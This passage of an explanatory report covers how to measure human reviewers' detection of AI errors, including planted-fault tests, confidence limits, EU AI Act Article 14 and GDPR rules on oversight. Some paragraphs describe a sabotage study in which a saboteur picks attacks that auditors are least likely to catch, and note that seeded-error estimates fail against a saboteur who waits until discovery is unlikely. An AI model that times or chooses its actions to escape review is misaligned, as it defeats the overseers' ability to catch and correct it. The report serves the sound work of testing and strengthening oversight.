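Chance alone makes this estimate rough. With 8 of 20 planted faults caught, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 19% to 64%, so the number of remaining faults could be from about 7 to 51. That range allows for chance in how many planted faults were caught, but not in how many natural ones were.

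The assumption of equal difficulty is a bigger problem. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, nine of 12 programmers fixed the defect in one task and one of 12 fixed the defect in another. If reviewers had found 12 natural faults, the estimate would depend almost entirely on which kind of defect the company had planted:

| Planted faults found | Estimated natural faults | Natural faults remaining |
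|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 (ignored refunds) | 16 | 4 |
| 8 of 20 (the example above) | 30 | 18 |
| 1 of 12 (merged back-to-back classes) | 144 | 132 |

A company can reduce this problem by copying real faults from its own records. But those records contain only the faults that somebody noticed, and the ones everyone missed are probably harder to find.

Error seeding does not work against an adversary who chooses when to act. Ordinary bugs occur regardless of who will review the code or how tired they are, but a saboteur can wait until discovery is unlikely. If reviewers find no sabotage, n is 0 and the formula gives an estimate of zero, however many planted faults they missed.

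The sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues suggests that a saboteur could choose attacks that reviewers are likely to miss. After each attack, the saboteur rated how easy it would be to detect, and these ratings correlated moderately with how well human auditors did (r = 0.53, from 11 projects). The auditors' average identification score, which gave extra weight to major flaws, was 24.7%, but they scored zero on the two attacks that the saboteur had rated hardest to detect. A company that relied on the average would have overestimated how well its auditors would do against those two attacks.

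### How many planted faults a claim needs

A reviewer who finds all 60 faults that an organisation has planted could still miss about one fault in 20. If the reviewer's true miss rate is m, the chance of finding all 60 is (1 − m)⁶⁰, which is still 5% when m is 4.9%. In general, if a reviewer misses none of k planted faults, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3 ÷ k.

| Claim about the true miss rate | Planted faults needed, with no misses |
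|---|---|
| Below 26% | 10 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

One miss in 60 raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 8%. The limit also applies only to the mixture of faults in the test. If the test had ten faults of each of six kinds, a perfect score would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 26% for any one kind.

These numbers are hard to reach if faults are planted at a realistic rate. A reviewer who reads 100 outputs a day, 3% of them with planted faults, would need 20 working days to see 60 such outputs and about 100 days to see 299. By then the company may have changed the AI system, and the result might not apply to the new system's errors.

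Ranking individual reviewers also takes many planted faults. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from ability rather than luck. About 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score affects someone's job, and reaching that took between 159 and 324 images. The number rose over the years because most screeners' scores approached the maximum, which made them harder to tell apart. In the final half-year, more than half of the screeners hadn't seen enough images to reach even 0.7.

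### Planting faults in live work

A planted fault must not do any damage if the reviewer misses it. This is easy to ensure with a projected gun, which exists only on the screen, but harder with AI output that people act on. A hospital can't leave a false diagnosis in a patient's file to see whether a doctor objects, and a planted command must not run if the user approves it. The safest arrangement is probably to let the reviewer finish, record the decision, and remove the fault before anyone else sees the output. Someone has to keep a complete list of the planted faults and check that each one is gone, including from any data the company later uses to train a model.

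The second inspection at airports is important too, because a bag with a fake gun in it may also contain a real one. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may also wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it hasn't added an image. If 3% of AI outputs had planted faults and 0.1% had real ones, about 97% of the faults a reviewer caught would be planted, assuming both kinds were equally easy to catch. Reviewers could easily come to treat every alarming output as another test, so they need to know that they must report it anyway. The organisation has to check each report quickly against its list of planted faults, so that they don't delay its response to a real one.

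Planting faults also takes reviewers' time and involves some deception. The airport's screeners knew that the system was monitoring them but not which images were fake, which seems a reasonable model for other workplaces. Telling staff about the test respects them more than testing them in secret, and knowing that a fault could appear at any time helps keep them looking. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which is hard to justify when a score rests on a few dozen images. Doing the same in AI review could also backfire, because a reviewer who loses pay for missing planted faults but not for false alarms has a good reason to object to almost everything.

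## What the law asks of human oversight and what a detection rate adds

The EU's AI Act relies on people to catch dangerous failures and lists what a reviewer must be able to do, but it sets no minimum detection rate. Security screeners at many airports, by contrast, must reach a minimum detection rate under EU rules.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act covers oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

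The purpose of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply it to the deployer, the organisation that uses it, in a way that enables reviewers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
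- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 14 also requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this word makes effectiveness the legal standard, so a company that never checks whether its measures work hasn't met it. Such a company could provide a manual, a training course and a working stop button without learning whether its reviewers catch one error in ten or nine in ten. This reading is reasonable, but it doesn't specify what detection rate would be enough.

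The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border control, migration and asylum. If each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9% of them. If the same resemblance fools both, the figure could be close to 30%. The second check can also lead to more correct matches being rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of them, the pair could reject up to 20%. Only a test using matches already known to be correct or false would show how much the second person helps.

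### Why awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce

Article 14 appears to be the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias, automation bias, according to Laux and Ruschemeier. It requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, which is weaker than requiring them to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will just tell reviewers that the bias exists. Even 20 hours of training in AI didn't fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted errors.

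The duty also falls mainly on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias, such as the screen and the instructions. The deployer controls others, including workload, tiredness and time pressure. Article 26 requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles, read together, plausibly give deployers a duty to address it too.

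Proving a violation would be difficult, because one bad decision rarely shows that bias caused it. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 20% of errors and one with strong automation bias misses 60%. A single miss is only three times as likely from the biased reviewer, but six misses out of ten are about 46 times as likely. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting the review as an experiment would usually cost too much, so courts would probably rely on experts. An expert might notice from the time stamps that a reviewer had approved decisions too quickly to read them. A planted-error test done before the harm would also be useful evidence, but it couldn't establish what caused a particular mistake.

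Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to test against. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which a hiring system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The provider's own standard requires each group's invitation rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. The women's rate is only 75% of the men's, which suggests unfairness, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. The employer might reasonably judge the selection fair, and EU non-discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics.

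The Act's focus on automation bias may also encourage the opposite mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider could try to comply by making reviewers doubt the system more, which would lead them to overrule sound output. Someone denied a loan because a reviewer overruled a correct recommendation is also harmed, and a false-alarm rate would help reveal that harm.

Article 14 may not cover some influential systems, because a provider can decide for itself that a listed system isn't high-risk. It might do so, for example, because the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Automation bias could still make the system influential. Comparing people's decisions before and after they see its output would show whether it influences them.

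### Tests in a draft standard and a Spanish guide

Technical standards will fill in some of the detail. EU law presumes that a company following an approved "harmonised" standard complies with the requirements that standard covers, so many companies will probably do what the standard specifies and little more.

The draft European standard on human oversight has a clause called "Testing for automation bias", according to the contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. The heading suggests that the standard will go beyond awareness, which has a separate clause. But the testing clause is less than a page long, too short for a detailed test method, and the heading doesn't establish that the tests must involve users. The text could still change, because DIN accepted public comments until 7 October 2026.

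Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, describes a planted-error test in a non-binding guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025). It suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, so that deployers can test and train reviewers before the system goes into service. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one, which tests correction as well as detection. The guide doesn't specify how many errors to plant or what result is good enough, and its examples don't measure how often a doctor rejects a correct dose.

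AESIA restricts the mode to test environments to avoid causing real errors, so the results may overstate how careful reviewers are in their normal work.

### When adding a reviewer changes which rules apply

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Adding a human reviewer can mean that these safeguards don't apply, so an organisation may want one even if that person catches nothing.

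The EU's Court of Justice limited this way around the rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that the rule applies if the automated score decisively determines the final decision, even if a person at the bank can decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

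The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are more permissive about automated decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). According to Inside Privacy, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

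The guidance is still in draft. The regulator, the ICO, released it for consultation on 31 March 2026 as *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Edwin Coe, a law firm, expected the final version later in the year, with a statutory code to follow. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

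Override rates can be hard to interpret as evidence that reviewers are meaningfully involved, though organisations may be tempted to use them that way. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, discusses an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this could reflect justified trust, but says it also raises doubts about how independently officers judge.

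Like Claude Code's approval rate, the officers' 95% agreement rate doesn't show how many errors they caught. Officers who rejected 5% of recommendations at random would produce the same figure. They would reject 5% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, so their sensitivity (d′) would be zero. If a regulator demanded more overrides, officers could provide them without judging any better. Detection and false-alarm rates together would show whether officers can tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

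### Evidence before relying on a reviewer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of a reviewer makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it does. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could use the algorithm.

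Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the EDPS describes, illustrates the danger. From 2016 to 2019 an automated system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but their targets rewarded the number issued, and many processed them without a proper check. These reviewers might have done well in a test without such pressure, so a test would have had to include the targets to provide the evidence Green wants.

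The hotline staff in Allegheny County are a good counterexample to the claim that people can't provide effective oversight. Walter (2023) cites them in *Human Oversight Done Right* to argue that oversight is worth keeping where it works. He describes Green as wanting to abandon oversight altogether, but Green's proposal would still allow it where evidence supports it, so their positions are closer than Walter suggests.

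Walter wanted the AI Act to require tests of human oversight for every high-risk use, as part of the conformity assessment that checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements. The simplest tests would compare results under human review with the results if nobody had intervened. In an article for The Parliament Magazine, he proposes randomised controlled trials. Both pieces were written while the Act was still a proposal, and Article 14 as adopted requires no such test.

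Unlike a detection rate, Walter's comparison accounts for good outputs that reviewers make worse. But it doesn't show whether people would have done better without the AI.

It is also unclear what should happen when reviewers fail. In his policy brief, Walter would limit or prohibit oversight that doesn't prevent harm, but in the magazine article, he would keep a system out of use in its current form if reviewers can't prevent its biases. Removing the reviewers makes sense if the AI rarely errs and the reviewers mostly make good output worse. If the AI errs often and the reviewers miss most of the errors, removing them saves money but doesn't help the people affected. Because Article 14 requires oversight of high-risk systems, a provider whose reviewers failed would have to improve the review or change the system.

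### What a detection rate leaves out

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) discusses accountability and empathy as reasons to involve a person, in addition to catching errors. A person or an organisation can be legally liable for harm, but an AI system can't. A person can also take account of circumstances that the system ignores. In the paper's example, a teacher learns that a struggling student is caring for siblings and extends a deadline.

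In a planted-error test, the experimenter would count that teacher's decision as a false alarm if the AI system had applied the deadline correctly. Someone who has lost a benefit may also want a person to hear their appeal and explain the outcome, and may find it degrading for a machine alone to decide, however accurate it is. An organisation has to assess these things separately, for example by checking how many people appealed, how long they waited, and whether whoever heard the appeal could change the decision.

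But accountability is related to detection. The EDPS warns against using reviewers as scapegoats when the real causes are poor training, bad screens or too many alerts. If an organisation's own tests show that trained reviewers usually miss 60% of a certain kind of fault, blaming a reviewer for missing one of those faults is hardly fair, because the organisation knew the check was weak and chose to rely on it.

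Reviewers can also notice a problem and let it pass. The EDPS describes a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. The participants were no more inclined to follow a fair AI system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Training such reviewers to spot discrimination might raise their detection rate in a test without changing whom they hire or lend to.

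### Cost and the problem with a pass mark

A checklist is much cheaper than an experiment because an auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have attended a course. But Langer and colleagues warn that checklists can produce compliance without effective oversight. Testing reviewers requires people who can design experiments, and small companies may not have them. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by testing reviewers when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result.

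That may be the wrong trigger, because a checklist can give a clear but misleading result. For example, the stop button may work perfectly while nobody notices when to press it. The severity of the possible harm would probably be a better trigger for requiring a test. Providers could also share the cost by testing the standard screen once with many reviewers, so that each deployer would need only a smaller test under its own workload.

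Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the expense. They propose that standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. This would be a cheaper way to keep the rules up to date, but it wouldn't show how well a particular group of reviewers performs.

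A company could meet a legal pass mark without improving its oversight. Suppose the law required reviewers to catch 80% of planted errors. The experts who checked EduPanel's scores caught 44% and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones. They could reach 80% just by objecting more readily, without getting better at telling flawed scores from sound ones, but they would then flag about 39% of the sound scores. A limit on false alarms would prevent this, but a company could still plant obvious errors, choose its best staff or let them practise on the same errors, so someone independent would have to choose the errors and the reviewers.

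### What a test report should contain

A report needs enough detail for a reader to judge whether the result applies to daily work. This made-up example is for a bank whose loan officers review an AI system's recommendations:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Accept or overrule the AI's recommendation on a loan, using the normal screen and records |
| Planted faults | 60 in total: 20 wrong incomes, 20 debts counted twice, 20 missing repayment records |
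| Base rate | 10% in the test (60 of 600 loans), about 2% in daily work |
| Reviewers | 12 of the bank's 80 loan officers, chosen at random; they knew it was a test but not how many faults there were |
| Time | 4 minutes per loan, with the usual daily targets |
| Detection rate | 30 of 60, or 50% (95% confidence interval 38% to 62%) |
| Detection by kind of fault | Wrong incomes 18 of 20, double-counted debts 9 of 20, missing records 3 of 20 |
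| False-alarm rate | 54 of 540, or 10% (8% to 13%) |
| Corrections | Officers corrected 24 of the 30 faults they flagged |
| New errors | Officers spoiled 11 of the 54 sound recommendations they challenged |
| Errors before and after review | 60 before, 47 after |

If each officer reviewed 50 loans, the test would take 40 hours of staff time in total, a small amount for a large bank. That excludes the time needed to prepare the faults and analyse the results.

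A summary that gave only the 50% detection rate would hide the bank's main weakness, that its officers almost never notice a missing record. It would also hide how much the effect of review depends on how often the AI is wrong. Review reduced the errors in the test by 13. If only 2% of recommendations were wrong in daily work and the officers behaved the same way, review would increase errors from 200 to about 320 in every 10,000 loans. The bank would need to reduce false alarms or require a second opinion before anyone overruled the AI.

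The EDPS discusses a proposal by Laux for "institutionalised distrust", under which organisations would share the results of tests like this. Anthropic has already published some results from its test of dangerous commands among Claude Code's permission prompts, but not the false-alarm rate.
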